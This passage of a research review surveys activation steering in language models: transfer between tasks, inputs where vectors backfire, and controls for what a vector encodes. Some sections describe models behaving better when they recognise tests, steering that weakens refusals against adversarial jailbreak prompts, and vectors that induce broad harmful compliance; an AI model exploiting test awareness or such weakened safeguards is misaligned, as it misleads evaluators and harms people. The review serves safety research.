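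The instruction in the prompt was no more dependable than the vectors. Over all 350 test problems, Qwen solved four fewer with the instruction and Gemma nine fewer. With the vectors, Qwen solved between seven and eleven more, and Gemma's total changed by at most two. Llama solved nine more with the instruction, a gain that only the linear probe matched.

Most of these differences are too small to interpret. Let g be the number of problems that steering fixes and l the number that it breaks. If steering had no effect on accuracy, each changed problem would be equally likely to be fixed or broken, and the net gain g − l would have a standard deviation of √(g + l). The largest gain on AIME is five problems. Even if steering broke none, five changes would all be in the same direction by chance one time in sixteen. This gain is also the best of many comparisons, so the table can't show whether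 these vectors transfer to AIME.

In each pair used to compute the vectors, the positive example is a correct solution by GPT-5.1 and the negative one is the steered model's own solution, whether correct or not. Qwen solves about four in five of these problems unaided, so most of its pairs probably contrast two correct solutions. Its vector may mainly encode how GPT-5.1 writes up an answer, and there is no obvious reason that would help with problems Qwen can't solve.

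Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, report a small gain from using a steering vector to prolong reasoning. In solutions to GSM8K problems by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they took the activations just before the final answer and subtracted those just before each reasoning step. Subtracting the resulting vector during generation moves the model away from finishing. Doing this on MATH-500, without retuning, raised accuracy from 36.40% to 38.20%.

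That is a gain of nine problems out of 500. It would exceed two standard deviations only if steering changed the outcome of about 20 problems or fewer, for instance by fixing 14 and breaking 5. Steering may have changed that few, since the method steers only just before the answer, but we can't tell from the two accuracies. The gain is therefore weak evidence of transfer. On GSM8K itself, applying the same kind of vector to every question raised accuracy by only 0.38 percentage points, or about five questions out of 1,319.

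Sun and colleagues also trained probes on GSM8K. The probes that identified which step the model had reached were at least 85% accurate on both MATH-500 and the general-knowledge questions of MMLU. A probe that predicted whether the final answer would be correct transferred less well. On GSM8K, it scored a correct solution above an incorrect one 87% of the time, but this fell to 73% on MATH-500 and 64% on MMLU. It fell to 60% on GSM8K problems when the prompt no longer required numbered steps. The activations that mark progress through a solution seem fairly general, while those that predict success depend on the task and the format.

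In *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) contrasted correct solutions in which the model's attention moved steadily forward through its reasoning as it wrote the answer with incorrect solutions in which it didn't. Steering with mean differences from GSM8K raised three reasoning models' scores by 1.1 to 2.3 percentage points on GSM8K and by 1.3 to 1.9 on SVAMP, another set of maths word problems. With vectors from MATH500, the models solved two to four more of the 60 problems on the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers.

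Each AIME gain is again too small to be convincing on its own. These models pick their words partly at random, so the number of solved problems would vary between runs even without steering. The SVAMP results are more persuasive because all three models improved with each of three ways of computing the vector. However, SVAMP is close to GSM8K in subject and difficulty, so these results only test whether the vector works on a similar task.

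In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) moved a vector further, from maths to logic and programming. They trained it to reproduce the effect of a hint containing the first half of the solution. In four small models, it raised the share of questions answered correctly at least once in eight tries by 3.7 to 9.1 percentage points on logic and by 1.5 to 3.0 on programming.

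Le and colleagues trained the models' weights at the same time, on questions with and without hints, so this isn't a plain test of transfer. The models came to depend on the hints. On the training questions, the two Qwen models' scores fell by 21 and 8 percentage points without them, and the vector recovered about half of the loss. Some of the gain on logic and programming may also come from making up for missing hints, which wouldn't help a model trained without them.

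The clearest transfer in RealControlBench is in decisions about using tools. Cai and colleagues computed vectors from single responses in which a model called a tool, asked for missing information or declined. They then applied these vectors throughout 600 longer conversations, in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Llama completed 18 conversations correctly without steering, 28 with an instruction and 42 with the best vector. At most 60 conversations can have changed outcome between no steering and the best vector, so the standard deviation of the difference is at most 7.7, and the gain of 24 is unlikely to be due to chance. The gains were smaller in Qwen, from 50 to 63, and in Gemma, from 3 to 7. Every steered model still failed on at least 89% of the conversations.

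### Hiding signs of an evaluation

Safety testers particularly need vectors that work outside their source data. A model that recognises a test may behave better on it than in ordinary use, which makes the result misleading. A tester could subtract a vector for this evaluation awareness during the test.

Computing the vector from the test itself would be risky because the test's prompts may differ from ordinary prompts in many ways, such as containing more harmful requests. The vector could then change how the model responds to harm as well as whether it recognises a test, and the tester would no longer be measuring the original model's behaviour. Using general prompts that differ only in whether they describe a test avoids this problem, provided that the vector transfers to the test.

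Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, computed steering vectors from 204 general contrast prompts for six models of up to about 14 billion parameters. To choose layers, they used a different, non-general dataset to measure how well each layer's vector separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. They then steered at the four best layers.

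In a test on 200 prompts that the models readily recognised as evaluations, steering alone made the models classify 27.0% as real use. It changed 35% of the classifications in the three models with at least 8 billion parameters and 19% in the three smaller ones. Rewriting the prompts to remove typical test wording changed 48.2%, and doing both changed 70.6%. If the two methods worked independently, doing both would change about 63%, so steering may work slightly better once the obvious clues are gone.

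These figures probably overstate how useful the vectors are to a tester. All 200 prompts started on the evaluation side, so a vector that made the model answer "deployment" to everything would score 100%. Testing random vectors would help rule this out, as would checking that the steered model still correctly identifies other evaluations and real requests. The measure also covers only what the model answers when asked about the prompt. A tester needs to know whether the steered model behaves as it would in ordinary use, and steering could change its answer without changing its behaviour.

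### What could reconcile the results

These studies differ in how much they used the target task. Kelkar and colleagues chose the sign and strength of their vectors on sycophancy questions, while Subbiah and colleagues kept the settings from the source task, as did Cai and colleagues in the maths test. The role vectors might have looked much worse with settings fixed in advance, and some of the writing vectors might have regained their effect at a new strength.

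How well a vector works also depends on the target behaviour. The models can already disagree with a user or ask for a missing file name, so a vector only has to make these behaviours more likely. Solving a competition problem requires many correct steps in a row, and adding a constant vector can't supply a step that is beyond the model's ability. *Steerable but Not Decodable* found that function vectors also depend on what the model can already do. Their average accuracy was 0.07 to 0.21 higher in instruction-tuned models than in the corresponding base models.

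By this account, a vector should transfer when the source and target tasks share the problem that it corrects. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) tested a version of this idea in models that control robots. Its method suppresses the directions in which activations vary when a robot fails at a task. An intervention computed from one task helped more on another when the two tasks' failures overlapped more in activation space, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.49 on two benchmarks. The paper concludes that shared failures drive the transfer, but the overlap accounts for only 9% and 24% of the variation in the gains, so most of that variation has other causes.

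The angle between two vectors is less useful for predicting whether a vector will work on a different task. The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built one and still worked, like the BBH vector on MMLU in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

Different measures may also explain some of the disagreement. Kelkar and colleagues use log-probabilities, which can show a small effect on every question, even when the answer stays the same. A maths benchmark score changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, and AIME 2024 has only 30 questions. A vector could therefore influence the model similarly in both settings but seem to transfer in only one.

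Researchers can also avoid steering on tasks that differ too much from the source. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, found that several methods improved TruthfulQA scores but made models worse at GSM8K and MMLU. Their method compares each prompt's activation with those of the source examples and weakens or skips the steering when the two differ too much. This protects other tasks, but it doesn't make the vector useful on them. It might also block useful transfer, such as that from role-playing to sycophancy, where the source and target texts have little in common.

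To tell whether a poor result comes from the direction or the settings, a researcher would have to test both the source task's vector and the target task's own vector on the target task, each with settings chosen on the source task and again with settings chosen on the target task. None of the studies of writing styles, sycophancy or maths covers all four combinations, so none can fully separate the two explanations.

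## Inputs on which a vector has no effect or the opposite effect

Computing a steering vector from the target task removes one cause of failure, but the vector can still have no effect or the opposite effect on some of the task's inputs. A mean difference is an average over pairs of examples, and an individual input may need a different direction.

### How averaging loses or reverses the effect

A mean-difference vector can have no effect on any input, even when a suitable direction exists for each one. Suppose half of the inputs need their activation to shift by (1, 1) to show the behaviour, and the other half need (1, −1). The mean difference is (1, 0), because the second numbers cancel. At strength α, every activation ends up √((α − 1)² + 1) from its target, which is at least 1. If the answer depends only on the second number, the vector has no effect at any strength.

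Suppose four fifths of the inputs need a shift of (1, 0) and one fifth need (−1, 0). The mean difference is (0.6, 0), which pushes the minority the wrong way. A larger α pushes both groups further in that same direction. More examples from the same task don't help either, because a fifth of them will again belong to the minority.

The average effect can hide this. Let dᵢ be the shift that input i needs, and suppose that the effect on that input is the dot product of dᵢ with the vector v. Since v is the average of the dᵢ, the average effect is

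(1/N) Σ dᵢ · v = v · v = ‖v‖²

which can't be negative. On its own extraction examples, the vector therefore works on average no matter how many of them it harms. In the second example, the average effect is 0.36, made up of +0.6 for the majority and −0.6 for the minority. If the minority needed (−6, 0), the mean would be (−0.4, 0) and would push four fifths of the inputs the wrong way, yet the average effect would still be positive.

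### How often steering backfires

Tan and colleagues were the first to measure anti-steerable inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues investigated why some datasets contain many more of them than others. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits and opinions. For each set, they computed a mean difference from 250 pairs, added it at layer 13 with α = 1 and measured its effect on each of 500 other questions. The effect is the change in the model's score for the answer that shows the trait, minus the change in its score for the other answer. A question is anti-steerable if the effect is negative.

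Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Even a tiny change in the wrong direction counts, so a vector with no systematic effect would have the opposite effect on about half of the questions. In the worst datasets, therefore, steering has no consistent effect rather than a reliably opposite one.

Changing the extraction prompts did not stop vectors from having the opposite effect on some questions. The researchers tested seven types of prompt, each including at least one of three elements: the answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, and five worked examples. Vectors from all seven types raised the average score for the trait, and none was clearly best, but each had the opposite effect on between 29% and 43% of the questions. Vectors for the same trait differed across prompt types,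 with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. All the test questions used one format, which might have favoured vectors from similar prompts.

In Braun's longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the average effect on the six most steerable datasets was 2.12 to 3.15, depending on the prompt type. That is enough to turn an even choice into an 89% to 96% preference for the trait. Steering still lowered the preference for the trait on 9.5% to 22.5% of the questions.

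The study concludes that unreliability is mainly a property of how the model represents the behaviour, and that better extraction data can't fix it. This fits the results for whole datasets, which were easy or hard to steer with almost every prompt type. But on individual questions, vectors from different prompt types often succeeded on different ones, so another vector may work where one fails. The effects of the vector from worked examples even correlated negatively with those of many others.

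### Agreement among the pairs

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the extraction activations that predict how well steering works on a dataset. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the vector and the difference in activations within each pair. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

The longer study also compares the average length of the individual differences with the length of their mean. The ratio is about 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable ones. If all the differences had the same length, the average cosine similarity would be one divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 and below 0.25. Lengths varied by a similar proportion within every dataset, so a few very long differences, as in the (−6, 0) example, probably don't explain the failures.

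The cosine similarities between differences can be low even when the vector works on every input. This can happen if each difference consists of the same useful shift plus a lot of unrelated noise, because averaging removes the noise. The similarities are also lower when different inputs need conflicting shifts, and averaging does not resolve that conflict.

High agreement can also be misleading. When the prompts contained instructions and no answer letter, vectors from only ten pairs had cosine similarities above 0.95 with the full vector in most datasets, but they steered no better than vectors from other types of prompt. The similarity is probably high because all the positive prompts for a dataset share one instruction and all the negative prompts share another, so every difference contains the contrast between the two instructions. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing datasets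 that use the same type of prompt, but not for choosing between types of prompt.

### Separation along the vector

The second property is how well the vector separates positive from negative activations. Project each activation onto the line through the two means, and let m₊ and m₋ be the average positions of the two groups on that line, and s₊² and s₋² their variances. The discriminability index is

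d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

which is the distance between the groups measured in standard deviations. Suppose the means are at 1 and −1 and both groups are normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4, and only about 2% of the activations lie on the wrong side of the midpoint. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and 31% do.

Across the 36 datasets, those with a higher d′ tended to have a larger average effect and a smaller share of anti-steerable questions. Both rank correlations were statistically significant, as were those for directional agreement with the same two measures.

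The two measures, d′ and agreement, can detect different failures. If all the negative activations in the two earlier examples lie near (0, 0) and each number has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group of inputs, d′ is only about 1 in the second example, where the vector harms a minority. In the first example, d′ is 10, because every positive activation lies at about 1 along the vector and every negative one at about 0. The inputs conflict only in the second number, which the projection discards. Agreement is about 0.7 in this example, which gives at least some warning.

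Linear classifiers separate the two groups better than the mean difference does, even in datasets where steering works badly. But the better separation may come from overfitting, because Braun trained and tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 numbers.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no such link for a simpler measure, the size of the difference between positive and negative activations. Across 50 behaviours, this size had a correlation of −0.045 with how strongly the steered text showed the trait, so a longer steering vector is not a sign of a better one. This doesn't contradict the result for d′, which also accounts for the spread within each group.

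A direction can separate examples with and without a concept well and still fail to steer the model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in the activations but whose directions barely affect the output when added. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions in the outputs of attention heads that distinguish a concept well but suppress it when added. Because d′ measures separation using only the recorded activations, it can't detect either problem.

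Both measures take little compute, because a researcher can calculate them before the model generates any steered text. A low value is a reason to check the contrast pairs, look for subgroups or try another method. The measures should be calculated on new pairs, since a vector separates the pairs it was extracted from too well. *Predictable Steering*, by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, also uses d′ to find the best layer without a full search. But Braun's evidence consists of correlations across multiple-choice datasets in one 7-billion-parameter model. It doesn't establish a threshold below which steering fails, and a value for a whole dataset can't identify the inputs on which the vector will have the opposite effect.

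### Choosing a direction for each input

If inputs need different directions, one remedy is to prepare several and choose among them for each input. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, do this for the attention-head method of Li and colleagues. Unlike a vector computed from the test input itself, all the directions are ready before the test. The method has five steps:

1. Record the output of each attention head on positive and negative examples, and use probes to find the most informative heads.
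2. For each of these heads, divide the positive activations into between two and six clusters, and the negative ones into the same number.
3. Pair every negative cluster with one positive cluster. Each pair gives a direction, from the negative centre to the positive one. Of all possible pairings, keep the one whose directions are most similar to each other.
4. While the model writes, compare the head's current activation with the prepared directions and choose one. The "nearest-cluster" version uses the direction that belongs to the closest centre. The "min-perp" version uses the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation, which turns the activation as little as possible.
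5. Add the chosen direction at a fixed strength.

In the example with (1, 1) and (1, −1), suppose the first group's negative activations lie around (0, 2) and the second group's around (0, −2). Clustering finds both groups, and the correct pairing gives two perpendicular directions. The wrong pairing gives (1, −5) and (1, 5), which point almost opposite ways, so step 3 rejects it. A new input at (0.1, 1.8) is closest to the first group and gets (1, 1). If both groups' negative activations lay around the same point, a new input's activation wouldn't show which direction to use.

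The pairing rule works less well when groups need opposite shifts. If one group needs (1, 0) and another needs (−1, 0), both possible pairings give exactly opposite directions, so the rule doesn't distinguish the right pairing from the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues tested the method mainly on TruthfulQA, scoring free-form answers by truthfulness times informativeness. They computed the directions from half of the questions. They repeatedly divided the other half, choosing the settings on four fifths and scoring the answers to the remaining fifth. The table compares min-perp with a single direction per head and with SEA, an earlier method that replaces the activations with projections instead of adding a vector.

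| Model | No steering | One direction per head | SEA | IDEEA, min-perp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.873 | 0.785 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.835 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.271 | 0.572 |
| Average | 0.601 | 0.664 | 0.707 | 0.752 |

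On average across the six models, min-perp improved the unsteered score by 34.2%, nearest-cluster by 28.5% and SEA by 17.4%. Min-perp's lead over SEA comes entirely from Gemma 2 2B, where the score doubled from a low base. On the other five models, SEA averages 0.794 and min-perp 0.788. Comparing min-perp with one direction per head is more relevant here, because both methods steer attention heads in the same way. Min-perp scored higher than one direction per head on four models and slightly lower on two.

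Most of the gain came from more informative answers. Averaged over the six models, min-perp raised informativeness from 0.73 to 0.85 and truthfulness from 0.87 to 0.90. Refusals such as "I have no comment" count as truthful but uninformative. In Llama 2, using one direction per head reduced refusals from 36.5% to 30.6% of answers, while other uninformative answers rose from 0.5% to 14.5%. These figures don't support Wang and colleagues' suggestion that a single direction pushes many inputs towards refusals. Min-perp reduced refusals much further, to 8.1%.

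It is also unclear whether the gain comes from matching the direction to the input. Dropping the one-to-one pairing lowered the nearest-cluster score by 0.033 on average, so the way the directions are built matters. Testing whether the choice of direction also matters would require a control that picks one of the prepared directions at random for each input. Counting the answers that got worse would show whether the method reduces the number of anti-steerable inputs or only raises the average.

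On other tasks, tested only with Llama 3 8B, the better version varied. For turning left-leaning opinions into right-leaning ones, min-perp succeeded 50.6% of the time, nearest-cluster 46.2% and one direction per head 36.6%. On prompts designed to provoke toxic answers, nearest-cluster gave safe responses 84.7% of the time, one direction per head 79.1% and min-perp 78.9%. A feature from a sparse autoencoder did better than all three, at 91.7%. Nearest-cluster outperformed a single direction on this test even though the directions came from a different safety dataset.

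IDEEA uses the same kind of data but divides the examples among more directions. With six clusters, each average uses about a sixth of the examples, so its noise variance is about six times as large. IDEEA also adds a third setting to tune, the number of clusters, to the number of heads and the strength. This raises the number of combinations in this study from 9 to 45. Wang and colleagues tuned all three settings on TruthfulQA questions, so their main result doesn't show how well the method works with settings fixed on other data. Recording the activations takes about five minutes on one graphics processor, and the clustering runs on an ordinary processor.

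Both the direction and the layer can depend on the input. *Where to Steer* (2026) found that the best layer varies from one input to another, and trained a model to predict it from the input's activations.

### Splitting a vector into parts

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* instead examines the components of a mean difference. The method records the activation at every token of the positive and negative responses. It matches each positive activation with the most similar negative one in the same batch and subtracts the two, which should cancel much of what comes from the token itself. A small sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 16 directions, using about four for each difference. The researchers steer the model with each direction and ask a language model to describe the change. They also use language models to discard directions that are irrelevant, duplicated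 or poorly described.

In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the method found four parts of a vector that contrasts medical questions with general instructions. The parts related to cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. Each brought out more consistent concepts across prompts than the whole vector, with an average similarity between concepts of 0.25 to 0.38, compared with 0.21 for the whole vector (the mean difference). In vectors computed from unsafe and safe responses, some parts worked against the intended effect, which may help explain why the whole vector often did little.

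Some of the improvement comes from the filtering, because randomly chosen differences also became more consistent after the same filtering. A standard matrix decomposition produced parts about as consistent as the autoencoder's, though they often represented different concepts. The parts also depend on the training sample, the random starting point and the number of directions, so the same vector can be split in other ways.

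The method needs far more data than a mean difference. The experiments used 8,192 responses from each side, a fifth of them for validation, and many calls to language models to describe and filter the parts. The researcher also has to choose the number of directions, the steering strengths and the filtering rules. Unlike IDEEA, the method has no rule for matching parts to inputs. In the first example, it might recover both (1, 1) and (1, −1), but the researcher would still have to choose which one to add to a given input.

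## Testing whether the direction causes the change, and what else it changes

A steering vector can raise the score on its target task without representing the concept it is named after. Suppose a vector meant to reduce sycophancy makes a model agree less often with users who are wrong. The model may be relying more on facts learned in training, or it may be disagreeing with users more often in general, including those who are right. The vector could also raise the score by favouring one answer letter, or by disrupting the model enough to weaken any tendency it had.

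The simplest control is to run the same questions without steering, which shows how much the output changed but not why. Knowing why matters most for a vector computed on the benchmark, because the vector may encode the benchmark's format or topic. A vector computed from general data can't have picked these up, but it may do little for the task or damage other abilities, so tests of overall performance matter most for this kind of vector.

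### Random vectors

If a random vector of the same length raises the score just as much, the direction doesn't matter. But two vectors of equal length can disturb a model very differently. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore set the strengths to equal Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unsteered model, as Kaneko and colleagues did, in this case about 0.1 on unrelated prompts. For small pushes, the divergence is roughly

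½ α² vᵀFv

where the matrix F measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. A vector with vᵀFv = 0.2 reaches 0.1 at α = 1, while one with vᵀFv = 0.002 needs α = 10.

A mean-difference vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B raised the score of the intended answer, relative to the other answer, by an average of 4.23 on 128 multiple-choice questions. None of 320 random vectors did as well, but their average effect was 1.12, about a quarter as large. Without this control, researchers would have attributed that quarter to the concept of sycophancy.

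Random vectors are easy to beat, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to any given steering vector. If each activation has d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and the steering vector has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.014 for Qwen3-14B, where d is 5,120. Beating random vectors shows that the steering vector works better than unrelated directions, but many related directions may work too.

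### Shuffled signs

A harder control reuses the extraction pairs. For each pair, the researcher flips a coin to decide whether to reverse the difference dᵢ between its activations, and then averages:

v_shuffled = (1/N) Σ sᵢdᵢ, where each sᵢ is +1 or −1

This keeps the texts and the ways they vary, but removes the consistent distinction between positive and negative examples. Luo and colleagues also drew random vectors from the eight directions in which the activations varied most.

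| Control vectors | 95% had an effect below | At least as strong as the real vector | Standard deviation of cosine similarity to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 |
| Random within the eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 |
| Shuffled signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 |

Luo and colleagues set a significance level of 1% in advance. The real vector passed against both kinds of random vector but failed against the shuffled vectors, with a p-value of 1.6%, which would have passed at the more common 5% level.

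The four shuffled vectors that beat the real one had cosine similarities to it of 0.80 to 0.93, so they were partly copies of it. The standard deviation of this similarity is approximately

A = √(average of (dᵢ · u)²) / √(average of ‖dᵢ‖²)

where u is the direction of the real vector. If 36% of the pairs' squared length lies along u, A is 0.6, close to the value in this experiment. More pairs don't help, because the part along u and the total length of the shuffled vector both shrink in proportion to 1/√N. Using equal numbers of plus and minus signs does help, since it cancels the shift that all the pairs share. Luo and colleagues used this version in a later experiment.

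Their measurements also show that many directions reduce sycophancy on these questions, though the real vector has the strongest effect. Vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real one had 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85%. Reversing the real vector changed the score by −3.90, so the effect depends on direction and isn't just a response to being disturbed.

Shuffling the signs can't detect an accidental difference that all the pairs share. If every positive answer is longer than its negative counterpart, shuffling removes the consistent difference in length along with the behaviour, so a vector that encodes only length could still beat the shuffled ones. A vector fitted to a benchmark could pass this test because of the benchmark's format.

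Luo and colleagues also tested whether the real vector did better than the controls on the questions where it worked worst. The vector failed this test against all three kinds of control. Passing the full test is possible, because vectors for continuing English text in French passed it in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but they no longer passed when a further check allowed for small departures from the test's assumptions.

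### A vector for a competing concept

Researchers can test whether a vector carries one concept or a broader category by comparing it with a vector for a rival concept. Xu and Sun (2026) made this comparison for Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. Kantian deontology holds that an act is right if it follows the right kind of rule, while act utilitarianism holds that an act is right if it brings about the most welfare.

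They used Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. On 64 moral dilemmas, they subtracted the activations under a neutral instruction from those under an instruction to apply one of the frameworks. They then steered the models on other dilemmas, and a language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how well it applied each framework. Write K(v) and U(v) for the Kantian and utilitarian scores with vector v. The measure of specificity is

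½ [K(v_K) − K(v_U) + U(v_U) − U(v_K)]

Suppose both scores are 0.5 without steering, and each vector raises the Kantian score to 0.7 and the utilitarian score to 0.6. Both vectors would probably beat a random one, but their specificity would be zero. Xu and Sun decided in advance that a difference below 1/12, or about 0.08, was too small to be useful.

Asking for a framework in the prompt gave a specificity of 0.74 to 0.98 on the first eight test dilemmas. Over 32 dilemmas, the steering vectors' specificity averaged 0.02 in Llama, 0.01 in OLMo and 0.00 in Qwen. In Qwen, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced the same answer word for word a third of the time.

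That comparison alone is less conclusive than it looks. The strengths were at most half of the vectors' natural length, and steering barely changed either score, so the vectors may have tied because neither had much effect. In a more informative follow-up at twice the natural length, the specificity of the framework vectors was 0.05 to 0.14, and the highest value came with a loss of text quality. Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tone, built in a similar way, reached 0.22 to 0.28. The test can therefore detect specific vectors, and it found much less specificity for the ethical frameworks.

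The two framework vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for the two tones. Each can be written as a shared part plus or minus a specific part:

s = (v_K + v_U)/2, d = (v_K − v_U)/2

When two vectors of length one have a similarity of 0.90, the part specific to each vector has 5% of its squared length. The shared part resembles the vector for an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework. So the contrast with a neutral instruction mostly captured the request to use ethical theory, and very little about which theory was requested.

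A researcher can contrast the two concepts directly in the extraction set, which gives the direction of d. Before the text became noticeably worse, steering along this direction at higher strengths recovered 25% to 40% of the separation that prompting achieved. For a vector fitted to a benchmark, a researcher can build the rival vector from the same questions in the same format. Both vectors then contain the benchmark's quirks, so comparing them largely cancels those quirks out.

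### Multiple-choice scores and free-form answers

Luo and colleagues used another contrast to separate truthfulness from disagreement. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They measured the model's preference for the correct fact both by scoring complete answer options and by comparing the probabilities of correct and incorrect continuations.

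When the user was wrong, steering raised the preference for the correct fact in both Qwen and DeepSeek on both measures. When the user was right, steering lowered that preference in three of the four cases, as expected if the vector mainly made the models contradict the user. The exception was Qwen's scores for answer options, which rose. A benchmark with only mistaken users would not have shown the decreases.

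Human ratings of free-form answers to the same prompts showed almost the opposite. Steering made Qwen state the correct fact to a mistaken user in only one more case out of 64, although its scores for answer options had improved. It made DeepSeek do so in 11 more cases, without doing worse when the user was right. The mean difference clearly outperformed the other extraction rules in Im and Li's comparison, but that lead also largely disappeared in free-form answers.

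One reason for the disagreement is that an answer's score can rise a lot without overtaking the other answer's score. On 1,024 questions based on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, steering raised Qwen's average preference for the correct answer by 0.37 but had no reliable effect on accuracy. Free-form answers avoid this problem and don't use answer letters, so they are a useful check on vectors computed from multiple-choice pairs.

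But they are harder to score. The automatic judge matched the human ratings so poorly that Luo and colleagues didn't use it for their main conclusions. They also cut answers off at 64 tokens, so nearly all of them ended early and the human ratings provide little evidence about longer text.

### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three ways a vector can be specific. General specificity means unrelated abilities, such as fluency and arithmetic, stay intact. Control specificity means steering preserves a closely related behaviour that should not change. Robust specificity means steering also preserves that related behaviour on a different kind of input.

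Their main example is steering models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The related behaviour is giving safe responses to requests that really are harmful. To protect it, they included refusals of harmful requests among the positive examples and chose a strength that increased compliance with harmless requests but not with harmful ones. They then tested the models on plain harmful requests and on harmful requests with added text designed to get past a model's safeguards. These are the percentages before and after steering with the mean difference:

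| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe responses to plain harmful requests | Safe responses to adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

The intended effect also appeared in a second dataset, where the models answered 15 to 34 percentage points more of the harmless requests. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K did not fall significantly with this vector. But safety under adversarial prompts fell by 5 to 30 percentage points with all five steering methods in all four models.

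Goyal and Daumé suggest that an adversarial prompt makes the model's activation for a harmful request resemble its activation for a harmless one, so the vector pushes the model towards answering the harmful request. A plot of activations in Qwen fits this explanation, but it covers only one layer and two dimensions. In a second experiment, they steered models to rely on the text in the prompt over what they learned in training, which also made the models easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

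The refusals in the extraction set seem to have protected the models mainly against requests like those in the set. A researcher could add adversarial prompts, but Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not help against new kinds of attack. Tests of related behaviour need inputs that differ from those in the extraction and development sets, whichever data the vector comes from.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow examples

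A steering vector can also have unwanted effects outside the task it was computed from. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector can also cause it. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, then computed each vector by subtracting the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same coding requests. They added this vector to the original model's activations.

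Before steering, the six models gave coherent harmful answers to at most 3% of the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. Steering with the vector raised this to between 11% and 58%, compared with 1% to 22% for the fine-tuned models. In the one model tested with other datasets, vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased harmful answers.

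As a control, Cao and colleagues built a vector in the same way from secure code. It produced no harmful answers on two benchmarks, so it is unlikely that just any vector from coding data would have the effect. But they multiplied both vectors by the same factor without first making them equal in length, so the secure-code vector may have pushed the model less. A random vector of the same length as the one being tested would be another useful control, since they cite earlier work in which random vectors weakened refusal.

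Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so the results show that the models became much less likely to refuse, but not whether they would misbehave without being asked. The extraction prompts were ordinary coding requests, so testing only on code would have missed the danger. A researcher who computes a vector on one narrow task should also test it on unrelated requests.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

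A vector can pass all these controls and still be a poor choice if a simple instruction works better. Wu and colleagues compared the two in AxBench, where prompting scored 0.894 and the mean-difference vector 0.239. LoRA scored 0.615 and full fine-tuning 0.676, though they ran full fine-tuning only on the 2-billion-parameter model and for only 20 of the 500 concepts. Prompting scored 0.71 on that model and 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while the mean-difference vector scored 0.24 on both.

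Newer trained methods have closed much of this gap, and Bao and colleagues' trained vectors beat prompting on the smaller model. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two sizes of Gemma 2. Besides how clearly the answers expressed the concept, they measured eleven possible side effects, including changes in relevance, fluency, knowledge, maths, social bias and safety.

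Several methods made the models express the concept more strongly than prompting did, but no activation-steering method did so in either model without larger side effects on average. For example, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.30 out of 2 in the larger model, while the eleven side-effect measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range. That average could come from a small loss on every measure or a severe loss on two, so the separate results matter too. A-PSR also learns to adjust its strength for each token at every layer, so its results don't show what a fixed vector can do.

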